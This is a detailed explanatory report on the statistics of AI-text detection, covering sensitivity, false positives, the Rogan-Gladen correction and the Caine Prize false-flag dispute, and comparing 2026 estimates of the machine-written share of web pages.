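The inequality is sound, but it doesn't specify how large TV is. Test results can set a minimum, because TV is at least a detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites alone, it caught 97.4% of them while flagging about 1% of human abstracts, so TV between those two sets of texts is at least about 0.96. Pangram missed most rewrites by the same model because of what it had learned, not because human and machine writing were nearly identical. TV may be smaller in everyday use, where people give models many different instructions and revise the results. So far, though, detectability has not collapsed as models have improved. Among the models that Desai and colleagues tested, the more capable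 ones were also better at detecting AI text.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied to Sadasivan and colleagues in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). Their point was that a tester with several texts from one source can combine the evidence. For *n* independent texts, the overlap between the two sources is at most

(1 − TV²)<sup>n/2</sup>,

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, provided that TV is above zero. If TV is 0.5, the best possible detector is wrong about a single text a quarter of the time. Given 20 texts that all come from the same source, its error rate falls below 3%. A smaller TV calls for more texts, roughly in proportion to 1/TV².

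Chakraborty and colleagues' result is of limited help in judging a single story. The story's sentences provide repeated evidence, but they are not independent, and a person may have written some and a model others. A web survey does not meet the result's conditions exactly either, since its pages come from many sources. The survey can still average over its pages, because it does not need to know which ones a model wrote.

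Suppose a detector flags 75% of AI articles and 25% of human ones. Its result for any one article is weak evidence. If a researcher runs it on 10,000 articles, half of them AI-generated, it will flag about 5,000, and chance will seldom move that count by more than 100. If the researcher knows both error rates, they can estimate the AI-generated share to within about two percentage points. More articles would narrow that margin, but they would not correct a mistake about the error rates.

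### The Caine Prize dispute

An accusation against one writer depends on the false-positive rate for that kind of writing, and on how common AI use is among comparable texts. In odds form,

odds of AI use after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate).

If one story in a hundred is AI-generated and a detector catches 97% of those, a false-positive rate of 0.0041% means that more than 99% of flagged stories are AI-generated. At a false-positive rate of 2%, only about a third are. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia make the same point about peer review, where violations may be so rare that a strong detector flags more people who followed the rules than people who broke them.

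In October 2026, the Caine Prize put "The Blue Fighter", a story by Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, under review. According to The Atlantic, the detector Pangram labelled all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) quotes Kundizeza saying that AI is "in certain ways biased against us".

The published tests do not establish the false-positive rate for prizewinning stories. The novels in Jabarian and Imas's collection date from before 2000, and Epoch AI's fiction came from established authors. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 165 human fiction passages, but a detector with a true rate of nearly 2% could also produce that result. If readers run many prizewinning stories through a detector, even a very low error rate will eventually produce a wrong accusation, and only the flagged stories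 will make the news.

To find out how Kundizeza had written the story, the prize's organisers interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published it, according to the Caine Prize's *Press* page. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of four draft documents, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the trustees confirmed the award on 11 November. They added that detection tools alone cannot reliably determine authorship. From 2027 the prize will require AI declarations from publishers who submit stories and from all shortlisted writers, as Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*.

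## Turning detector flags into an estimated share

A researcher estimating the AI-generated share needs to know only how many flags are wrong, not which ones, unlike the Caine Prize trustees, who had to judge a single story. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and it also applies to AI detectors.

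### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let π be the true share, *s* the sensitivity and *p* the false-positive rate. The detector correctly flags a fraction *s*π of all items and wrongly flags a fraction *p*(1 − π), so the flag rate is

*f* = *s*π + *p*(1 − π).

Collecting the terms in π gives *f* − *p* = π(*s* − *p*), and therefore

π = (*f* − *p*) / (*s* − *p*).

The estimated share equals the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The numerator is how far the flag rate exceeds the rate expected if no item involved AI, and the denominator is how large that excess would be if every item did.

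Suppose a detector flags 20% of a collection and has a false-positive rate of 4.5%. With a sensitivity of 0.725, the estimated share is 0.155/0.680, or 22.8%. With a sensitivity of 0.899, it is 0.155/0.854, or 18.1%, which is about a fifth lower.

In the first case, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point would lower the estimate by about 1.1 points, while raising the sensitivity by one point would lower it by only 0.3. Sensitivity is still the bigger worry in practice, because researchers can often measure a false-positive rate to within a fraction of a point, while plausible values for sensitivity may be tens of points apart.

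The difference *s* − *p* is called the Youden index. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out that the correction fails when this index is zero, because the flag rate is then the same whatever the true share. The formula can also give an impossible answer. For example, a flag rate of 3% with a supposed false-positive rate of 4.5% implies a negative share, which suggests the false-positive rate is wrong for that collection.

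The error rates are themselves estimates. If a researcher surveys *n* items, measures sensitivity on *m* texts known to involve AI and measures the false-positive rate on *r* texts known to be human, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + π²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m* + (1 − π)²*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*] / (*s* − *p*)².

Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of pregnant people in East Africa, where 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. A larger survey would have helped little because it shrinks only the first term.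 The formula also assumes that the validation study's error rates hold for the people surveyed, and it has no term for the possibility that they don't.

### False flags when AI text is rare

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 texts are AI-made and that a detector flags 1% of human texts. It wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human texts. Even if it catches all 100 AI texts, about half of its 199 flags are false. If it catches only 72.5% of them, 58% of its flags are false.

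With perfect sensitivity, the flag rate in this example is 1.99%, almost twice the true share. The correction gives (1.99 − 1)/(100 − 1) = 1%, which is correct. The proportion of flags that are false falls as AI text becomes more common. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study that classifies whole websites, calculates that about one flag in six would be wrong if 5% of sites were mostly AI-generated and the false-positive rate were 1%.

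When the true share is low, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can also change the conclusion. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) compares several analyses of a coronavirus antibody survey in Santa Clara, California. The original analysis estimated prevalence at 0.7% to 1.8%, and a later Bayesian analysis estimated it at 0.3% to 2.1%. A third analysis gave a range that included zero. Estimates of AI use in the first months after ChatGPT's release are similarly sensitive to the false-positive rate.

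### Where the error rates come from

Text from before ChatGPT is most useful for measuring false positives when it resembles the text under study. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked two methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. One method, based on word frequencies, attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. Without a separate correction for each group, review papers would have seemed to involve more AI than other papers even if they did not. The correction assumes that the false positive rates measured on old papers still hold for new ones.

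Neither Elazar and Antoniak nor *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* could measure sensitivity on the texts under study, because neither had a record of who used AI. One option is to assume that the detector misses no AI-generated text. In the worked example, this gives 0.155/0.955, or 16.2%, which is a lower bound if the false-positive rate is right.

The other option is to borrow a sensitivity from a benchmark, a collection of texts of known origin. The worked example uses two values for open Pangram. The higher one is based partly on texts from the collection that supplied open Pangram's training data. Visokay and colleagues left those texts out.

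*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap for an ordinary trained classifier. The classifier matched or beat specialised detectors when the training and test texts came from one benchmark, but did worse on unfamiliar topics and generators. Training on several benchmarks did not fully solve the problem. At a usable threshold, a detector with a high AUROC could still label most human text from unfamiliar domains as machine-generated.

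Sensitivity can also collapse when people move to newer models. He and Govindan's classifier uses the Binoculars scores of 15 pages to decide whether a website's prose is mostly AI-generated. In April 2025 they built 45 sites with the commercial website builder Wix, and the classifier missed about 2% of them. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 new sites, and the classifier missed every one. The median page scored 0.97, which is typical of human writing, up from 0.86 for the old sites. The commercial version of Pangram still identified all the new sites, so their text evidently contained signs of machine writing that Binoculars missed. A researcher who applied the 2025 sensitivity to these sites would conclude that none of them were AI-generated.

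### The model of Visokay and colleagues

Visokay and colleagues use the same reasoning as Rogan and Gladen but estimate the error rates and the share together, using 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. Their method is Bayesian, so each unknown quantity starts with a prior, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data. The data then shift or narrow the range of plausible values.

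Visokay and colleagues use the 30 snapshots from January 2019 to December 2021 as the control for false positives. They assume that these pages contain very little AI text, so nearly every flag is an error. If some early machine text was present, the measured false-positive rate would be too high and the estimated share too low.

With its threshold set to flag 1% of human benchmark text, open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only control pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Binoculars flagged about 3% of each. Correcting open Pangram's 28.5% flag rate on bilingual pages with its English-only false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 0.725 would give an estimated AI share of 35%, even if none of those pages involved AI. The statistical model therefore uses separate false-positive rates by language, page length, type of web address and site centrality.

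Open Pangram flagged 1,593 pages in a control set of 20,100, which had 670 pages from each snapshot. To check that these flags were errors, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on the same set. It flagged 2 pages, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged. This is good evidence that the control pages contain hardly any AI text, although both detectors come from the same company.

Even for one detector, the false-positive rate depends on how researchers use it. Pew Research Center ran open Pangram on pages from the same archive, but chose its own cut-off and extracted the text differently. The detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Researchers therefore cannot simply use the error rate from one study to correct the flag rate from another. Pew published its flag rates without correcting them for false positives or false negatives.

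Visokay and colleagues rely on benchmarks for sensitivity, but results differ so much between collections that they did not settle on one value for English. On collections unrelated to its training data, open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the English texts that involved AI. For other languages, they had only one suitable collection, and its machine text came from 2023-era models. More than half of the non-English pages in their web sample are in languages that none of their validation texts cover.

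A second detector can provide further information about sensitivity. If two detectors err independently, the fraction of pages that both flag is

π*s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − π)*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>.

Similar expressions give the fractions of pages that only the first detector flags, only the second flags, or neither flags. The four fractions add up to one, so they give only three independent equations. As *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* explains for medical tests, there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Control pages can supply both false-positive rates, and therefore both specificities, which leaves three equations for three unknowns. In principle, the pattern of agreement between the detectors then determines both the share and the sensitivities.

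This works only if the detectors' errors are independent, which Visokay and colleagues tested. Among 1.77 million English control pages, both detectors flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But on AI text they tended to miss the same items, with a correlation of 0.27 on RAID, so Visokay and colleagues expect their estimate to be somewhat low. They left Pangram 4 out of the model because its misses correlated even more strongly with open Pangram's (0.43).

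Medical statisticians have studied the effect of such overlaps. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimated error rates, but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study of tests for a parasitic disease, found that a good fit to the data hardly helps to identify the right pattern of dependence. Checking the fit of a web model may therefore not reveal a wrong assumption about dependence.

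The last step is reweighting. The researchers deliberately sampled more pages from well-connected sites than a simple random draw would contain. They estimate the share π<sub>c</sub> in each group of similar pages and weight it by *N*<sub>c</sub>, the number of eligible pages of that kind in the whole snapshot:

overall share = Σ *N*<sub>c</sub>π<sub>c</sub> / Σ *N*<sub>c</sub>.

In an invented example, half of a sample comes from central sites, where 12% of pages involve AI, and half from obscure sites, where 28% do. The sample average is 20%. If obscure sites hold 90% of all pages, reweighting the sample to match raises the estimated share to 26.4%.

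### How much the data can determine

The second detector, Binoculars, adds very little. In the fitted model, its Youden index for the control period is between −0.06 and 0.04, depending on the kind of page, so its flags barely distinguish AI pages from human ones. Its fitted sensitivity in that period is 4.6%, although it caught 34% to 73% of AI texts on the benchmarks. The control pages contain so little AI text that the 4.6% figure may partly be an artefact. But even in the most recent snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged. He and Govindan's results with newer models suggest one reason.

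The fitted values for open Pangram also differ from the benchmark result in the worked example. Its Youden index reaches 0.97 for some English pages, and the index cannot exceed the sensitivity, so the fitted sensitivity for the control period must be at least about 0.97. The model lowers this sensitivity for later years, to no less than about 0.93. If the true sensitivity were closer to 0.725, the simple formula would give an English share nearly a third higher than the published estimate.

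The control period also tests the model. For 2019, the model estimates that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages involved AI, depending on how central their sites were, but Pangram 4's check suggests the true figure was close to zero. The model has evidently counted some false positives as AI text, and at the top of that range the error is several percentage points.

The deeper difficulty concerns changes after 2021. Suppose that the flag rate in the worked example rises from 20% to 25% over a year. At least three explanations fit the new figure exactly:

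- The share rose from 22.8% to 30.1%, and the detector's error rates stayed the same.
- The share stayed at 22.8%, and sensitivity rose from 72.5% to 94.4%.
- The share and the sensitivity stayed the same, and the false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 11.0%.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different combinations of the unknowns predict the same data. With more pages, the 25% could be measured more precisely, but this would not favour any of the explanations. A second detector could help to distinguish them, but Binoculars is too weak to help much, and Visokay and colleagues did not run it on pages without English. They acknowledge that, after the control period, only the prior distinguishes a shift in sensitivity from a change in the share.

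The main model allows each error rate to shift once, at the start of 2022, and then holds it fixed. The prior assumes small shifts are more likely. For a detector with a sensitivity of 72.5%, it puts 95% of the probability on a new value between about 62% and 81%. The fitted shifts were much larger. Open Pangram's sensitivity fell on English pages and rose on non-English pages, both times by more than three of the prior's standard deviations.

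The prior matters more for pages without English than for English-only pages. In a simpler version of the model, Visokay and colleagues varied how large a shift in sensitivity the prior allowed. The estimate stayed close to 33% for English-only pages but ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% for pages without English.

| Assumption | Estimated share, August 2026 | Fit to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates shift once after 2021 (15 versions) | 22.3% to 24.2% | Better than the next two |
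| Error rates never shift | 27.7% | Much worse |
| Error rates shift once, but the share never changes over time | 5.2% | Far worse |
| False-positive rates drift gradually after 2021 | 9% to 22% | About the same as a single shift, in a small pilot sample |

The data are strong evidence against the second and third assumptions. Gradual drift is harder to rule out, because the pilot could not distinguish it from a single shift. Under gradual drift, the model attributed much of the recent rise in flags to more false positives, and the estimated share fell late in the series. False positives could have risen, for instance if people have begun to write more like chatbots or if sites have adopted new page templates. But the rise would have to be large to account for most of the increase in flags, and Visokay and colleagues present no direct evidence of one.

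The published 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrow because the sample is huge and the main model allows the error rates to change in only one way. The interval assumes that model is right, so it excludes uncertainty about whether the error rates shifted once or drifted gradually, which matters far more. Visokay and colleagues therefore describe the latest level as conditional on specificity having changed only once. The model also doesn't account for similarity between pages from the same site, and this omission probably makes the interval narrower still. The rise since 2022 is much more secure than the exact level, because every version of the model that lets the share change over time and either keeps error rates fixed or shifts them once shows a large increase.

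### Labels that would settle the matter

The missing evidence is a random sample of recent web pages whose origin is known. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to combine a small sample of this kind with a large number of machine labels. The researcher runs the detector on every page, then uses the pages of known origin to measure how far its errors distort the total. For a share, the corrected estimate is

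flag rate on all pages + (missed AI pages − false flags) / number of labelled pages.

Suppose a detector flags 20% of a very large collection. Among 1,000 pages randomly chosen from it and reliably labelled, the detector misses 63 that involve AI and wrongly flags 35 that do not. The difference is 28 pages in 1,000, so the researcher adds 2.8 percentage points and estimates the share at 22.8%, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. Because the labelled pages come from the collection itself, the researcher does not need a benchmark or an assumption about how the error rates have changed.

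*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that useful predictions reduce the number of labels required by a fraction *R*², the squared correlation between the predictions and the truth. For the detector in the example, *R*² is about 0.51, so estimating the share to within one percentage point would take about 3,300 labelled pages instead of about 6,800.

Reliable labels are much harder to obtain. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that in medicine, experts may be able to establish the true diagnosis for a small group of patients. But nobody can reliably tell whether AI wrote a web page just by reading it, so the labels would have to come from records such as the draft histories that Schnell recommends keeping. Site owners who use AI heavily may be less willing to share their records, so a sample of volunteers could give a biased estimate.

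Researchers can create pages of known origin themselves. He and Govindan replaced the main text of 1,172 old websites with model-written text, leaving the menus and layout in place. Running a detector on pages like these measures its sensitivity on realistic web pages, and researchers can repeat the test whenever new models appear. To estimate a single sensitivity for the whole web, researchers would still need to know which models people use and how heavily they edit the output.

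A cheaper partial check would be to run a stronger detector on a random sample of recent pages. Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4 on control pages and benchmarks, but not on web pages from after 2021. Running Pangram on 1,320 pages cost He and Govindan about $100, so 10,000 recent pages might cost less than $1,000.

Pew made a similar comparison by running 62,370 pages through both open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3. The two detectors agreed on 96% of the pages. Pew also reports a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, because both detectors labelled most pages human. Such a comparison can reveal a large change in the weaker detector's errors, but it cannot replace known labels, because both detectors may miss the same text.

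## How much of the web is machine-written

In 2026, four teams published estimates for all or a large part of the web. Visokay and colleagues estimated a stock share, Dolezal and colleagues and Graphite estimated flow shares, and Pew Research Center estimated both. The estimates range from 10% to about 50%, and two teams' estimates for nearly the same material differ by a factor of three.

### The four estimates

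Visokay and colleagues drew 20,000 sites from each of 71 Common Crawl snapshots, then took a random sample of pages from each site. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that 23.6% of pages were AI-generated in August 2026, up from about 2% in December 2021. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

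Pew Research Center took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. It ran each page through the open Pangram detector and counted those that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold. Pew also estimated the AI share of newly published pages, but this required publication dates, which only 10% to 15% of pages carry in their code. Among dated pages from after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops and local businesses do, so the figure may not hold for new pages in general.

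To study how AI text affects the web's diversity and accuracy, Dolezal and colleagues sampled newly archived addresses from the Internet Archive. They aimed for 10,000 addresses for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, with no more than one from any host. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through the commercial detector Pangram if that paragraph had at least 100 words of English. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The limit of one page per host gives a site with thousands of pages the same weight as a site with one. Old pages that the archive discovered late also count as new, which would make the estimate too low.

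Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026, ran them through three commercial detectors and averaged the results. The share of articles that were mostly AI-generated reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It has stayed flat since, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. An earlier version of the study, which Axios covered in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), used a single detector and gave figures 3.3 points higher on average.

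Graphite found that its detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed between 0.1% and 2% of articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. At those rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction would lower the 49.9% estimate only to 49.6%. But the real miss rate is probably higher, because Graphite generated the test articles from short summaries and did not test AI drafts that people had rewritten.

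| Study | Material | Detector | What counts as AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | AI-generated or AI-edited | 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages, August 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | 490,000 English pages, no stated minimum length | Open Pangram, uncorrected | Score of 0.2 or more | 10% of pages, July 2026; 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT |
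| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per host | Pangram v3, uncorrected | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% of new sites by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles of at least 100 words | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, averaged | Most of the text | About 50% of new articles since early 2025 |

Pew presents its 35% as broadly in line with the 35% from Dolezal and colleagues. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because Pew's figure averages over more than three and a half years of publishing, the other covers only the first half of 2025, and both teams used detectors from the same company.

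### Why two estimates from one archive differ threefold

Pew and Visokay et al. both used open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, one month apart. Pew found that 10% of English pages were AI-generated, while Visokay et al. found 32.8%. The one-month gap explains less than one percentage point of the difference, since the English-only share was growing by 10.8 points a year.

Weighting does not explain the difference between the two estimates either. Pew's simple random sample already represents the pages in each snapshot, and Visokay and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the full set of eligible pages. The lowest AI share they found in any group of sites was 11.6%, so no reweighting of those groups could bring the total down to 10%.

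The minimum text length matters much more. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and only 58% of the archive's page captures passed. If the same proportion holds for English and none of the excluded pages involve AI, the English-only share of 32.8% would fall to 19.0% of all English-only captures. Assuming no AI text on short pages is extreme, but including those pages would lower the share. Among the pages they did include, they estimated a share of 15.2% for the shortest group and 30.2% for the longest.

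The definition of an English page may also differ. If Pew's sample includes pages that combine English with another language, it is better compared with English-only and bilingual pages together. Estimates from Visokay and colleagues put the share for that combined group at 27.6%. Counting short pages as free of AI lowers it to about 16%.

Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English-language captures if they did not first extract the main text. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but the whole range is 3 to 9 points higher, and that difference is still unexplained.

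Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the threshold. On pages from before ChatGPT, Visokay and colleagues' threshold had a false positive rate of 4.5% for English-only text, compared with about 1% for Pew's procedure. If those rates held for all captures, the looser threshold would add about 3 percentage points of false positives, enough to close the gap at the lower end of the range but not at the upper end. A looser threshold also catches more lightly edited pages. Neither team has published results for the same pages at both thresholds.

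Pew chose 0.2 so that open Pangram's results would closely match those of the commercial Pangram 3.3. The two detectors' similar totals therefore do not independently support the 10% figure.

The detectors also received different text. Pew submitted the whole body of each page, including any menus and footers, while Visokay and colleagues submitted only the main text. An AI-written article surrounded by ordinary menu text might score below 0.2. Dolezal and colleagues ran a similar test, wrapping AI text in web page code. The share Binoculars detected fell from 100% to 88.6%, but the commercial Pangram was unaffected. They did not test open Pangram, and Pew had already removed the code from its pages, so the size of the menu text's effect is unknown.

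Missed AI pages are the least promising explanation for the gap. Pew did not correct for them, but with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the correction would raise its estimate only from 10% to 12.6%. The corrected estimate would reach 32.8% only if Pew's procedure detected just 28% of AI pages. Open Pangram detected at least 66% in every English benchmark unrelated to its training data, although those tests used the other team's threshold and cleaner text.

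Differences in page length, language, threshold and text extraction could together account for the whole gap, but they do not obviously explain why it varies by domain. The estimates of Visokay and colleagues are about three times Pew's for .com and .org addresses, six times for .edu (6.1% against 1.0%) and more than seven times for .gov (5.8% against 0.8%). Pew's .edu and .gov figures rest on only about 16 and 5 flagged pages, and those of Visokay and colleagues cover all languages, but chance alone is unlikely to produce the .edu difference. Running both procedures on the same pages would show which steps matter. Visokay and colleagues plan to release their page texts and scores, which would make that fairly easy.

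For now, 10% better describes how often open Pangram finds AI text on a random English page, including pages with hardly any prose. The 32.8% figure is an estimate for pages with at least a paragraph or so of text, and it depends on the error model.

### A flat flow and an accelerating stock

Graphite's flow share has been flat since early 2025, yet the stock share that Visokay and colleagues estimate has grown faster since then. A flat flow does not imply a flat stock, because new pages keep replacing or joining older ones that contain less AI text. Let *s* be the stock share, *f* the flow share and *r* the turnover, meaning the fraction of the archive made up of new pages each year. If the pages that disappear are typical of the archive, the stock share grows at a rate of

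*r*(*f* − *s*).

With *f* and *r* constant, the solution is

*s*(*t*) = *f* − (*f* − *s*<sub>0</sub>)e<sup>−*rt*</sup>,

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting share. The stock moves towards the flow share and slows down as it gets closer. It cannot accelerate.

But the flow rose steeply in 2023, during the earlier period, so some acceleration in the stock is expected between the two periods. Suppose the flow share averaged 35% from February 2023 to January 2025, roughly what Graphite's figures suggest. The published growth rates imply stock shares of about 2% at the start of that period, 11% at the end, and 24% in August 2026. Dividing each growth rate by *f* − *s* gives the turnover needed to produce it.

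| Period | Average flow share | Average stock share | Growth, points per year | Turnover needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to January 2025 | 35% (assumed) | 6% | 4.6 | 16% a year |
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 50% | 17% | 8.1 | 25% a year |

If turnover had been 25% throughout, the stock would have grown by about 7.2 points a year in the first period instead of 4.6, so the rising flow explains only about a quarter of the acceleration. For the rest, either turnover rose by half or one of the inputs is wrong. The English-only series, which is closer to Graphite's material, leads to the same conclusion, with turnover rising from about 26% to 42%.

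The acceleration also appears in Pew's uncorrected data, so it is not just a product of the statistical model. The share of .com pages that Pew flagged was rising more and more slowly until early 2025, when it gained 0.8 points in half a year. It gained 1.2 points in the next half-year and 2.7 in the one after. Pew used the same detector and threshold throughout, but Visokay and colleagues also used that detector, so a gradual rise in its false positives would affect both series.

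If the acceleration is real, higher turnover is one plausible cause, because AI makes pages easier to produce. The DeGenTWeb study (He and Govindan), which classifies whole sites, examined older sites that had become dominated by AI text. The median such site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it, compared with 0.7 times for other sites.

The flow share may also still be rising outside Graphite's sample. Articles were an early use for AI writing, and their AI share may have levelled off while that of product descriptions, company pages and help pages was still changing. Graphite suggests that publishers stopped expanding their use of AI articles because these performed poorly in search, but that reason would not apply to a plumber's description of services. People can also use AI to rewrite existing pages, which raises the stock share without adding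 to a count of new articles. None of the four studies measures how often this happens.

The plateau could partly reflect writers moving to models that the detectors recognise less well. Graphite's tests on recent models suggest this effect is not large, since the highest miss rate for any detector and model was 4.9%, but it could still hide a small rise.

Dolezal and colleagues' flow estimate is harder to reconcile with the stock estimate. If 35% of new English pages had involved AI ever since mid-2025, the AI share of the stock, already at 32.8%, would have almost stopped growing. Either the AI share of new pages has risen well above 35% since then, or counting one page per host understates that share because AI-heavy sites publish more, or 32.8% is too high.

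### Language, domain type and centrality

The estimated machine-written share was 0.6 percentage points higher for English-only pages than for pages with no English in February 2023, and 15.8 points higher by August 2026. Visokay and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because English pages belong to different kinds of sites. They gave each language group the same mix of domain types, page lengths and link positions, and the gap barely changed, with shares of 32.5% for English-only pages and 16.8% for pages with no English. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence because detector sensitivity in other languages is poorly known.

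The AI-generated share of bilingual pages grew by 2.7 percentage points a year up to January 2025. It then grew by 9.2 points a year, almost as fast as the English-only share, and reached 20.2%. A page's language labels can reflect a menu or footer, so the faster growth does not necessarily mean that bilingual authors took up AI.

Differences between domain types are even larger. The share was 29.5% for .com addresses, 20.4% for .net and 14.6% for .org, but only about 6% for .edu and .gov. Universities and governments started using AI text later and have increased their use more slowly. When Visokay and colleagues gave every domain type the same mix of pages, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed from 23.6 percentage points to 18.9. The adjusted figure relies heavily on model predictions because many combinations of language, length and link position are rare on government sites.

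To compare central and obscure sites, Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank and divided them into six tiers. The top tier has about 900 domains, including those of Wikimedia, the Internet Archive, the European Union and Harvard. The lowest tier contains 90% of all domains. Sites in the bottom two tiers include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. In August 2026 the AI-generated share was 11.6% in the top tier and rose with each lower tier, reaching 27.5% in the lowest. The order was the same in all 15 versions of the model that let the AI share change over time and detector performance shift once. Differences in language, domain type and page length explain very little of the gap between tiers.

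Even the top tier now has about the same share of AI text as the web overall had in January 2025. Still, the two lowest tiers, which hold 70.5% of eligible pages, contributed 78.8% of the increase since December 2021. Nearly all of that came from rising AI use within those tiers, not from an increase in the number of obscure pages. With the mix of tiers held fixed, the AI share rose by 24.0 points in the lowest two and by 16.0 points in the other four.

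### Sites dominated by generated text

The AI-generated share of pages doesn't show whether many sites use some AI or some sites consist almost entirely of AI text. He and Govindan measured the second case directly by classifying 117,069 sites from Common Crawl and counting a site only if most of its informational prose was machine-generated. They meant to exclude sites where people wrote the text and a model polished it, and in tests the classifier wrongly included fewer than 1% of these.

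He and Govindan dated each site by its earliest archived page in their sample. The AI-dominated share rose from 2.0% of sites first archived in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025. By January to July 2026 it had fallen to 20.9%, though this probably reflects the classifier's limits more than a real decline. The classifier detected none of the test sites that He and Govindan generated with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other recent models, so they present their figures as lower bounds.

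Some of these sites existed before ChatGPT and changed after its release. He and Govindan compared pages from before and after the release on 34,172 sites and found a clear shift in Binoculars scores towards machine text on 4,774 of them, or 14.0%. When they shuffled the page dates at random, an average of 334 sites met the same test, so chance explains few of the cases. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and topics throughout, but its posts became shorter and more formulaic.

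Money appears to be a strong motive for running AI-dominated sites. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of these sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the others. The AI-dominated sites were also less likely to offer subscriptions or newsletters, which suggests that they earn more from single visits than from regular readers. One owner ran 18 such sites with over 290,000 posts in total, and each site credited all its posts to one invented author. These 18 sites could outweigh thousands of small-business sites in a count of pages, but they would add at most 18 pages to the sample of Dolezal and colleagues, which takes one page per host.

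People do come across AI-dominated sites when they search. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and 43.8% of them returned at least one such site in the top ten results. These sites ranked almost as high as others, with a median position of 12 against 11. Graphite, by contrast, reports that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. The two studies covered different search engines, and Graphite looked at articles rather than whole sites. An AI-dominated site may also rank well because of a reputation it earned before it switched to AI-generated content.

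### The forecast of 90%

Many discussions of AI on the web cite a forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. It comes from a 2022 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Harrison's *Experts* quotes the key sentence, which attributes the figure to unnamed "experts" and describes no calculation. According to Pierznik's *We're all dinosaurs and the asteroid is already in sight* (2022), the report draws on other books and articles, so the number probably did not originate with Europol. Later accounts still credit Europol, with EMARKETER's *Navigating the AI content boom* attributing the figure to a Europol study and Axios calling it Europol's estimate.

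The forecast also covered more than text. Europol's report, which UTS (2026) lists as *Facing reality? Law enforcement and the challenge of deepfakes*, defines synthetic media as anything that AI "generated or manipulated", including images and video. "As much as 90 percent" is an upper limit, so almost any result would be compatible with it. Europol published the report months before the use of ChatGPT and similar tools surged, and had very little data to go on.

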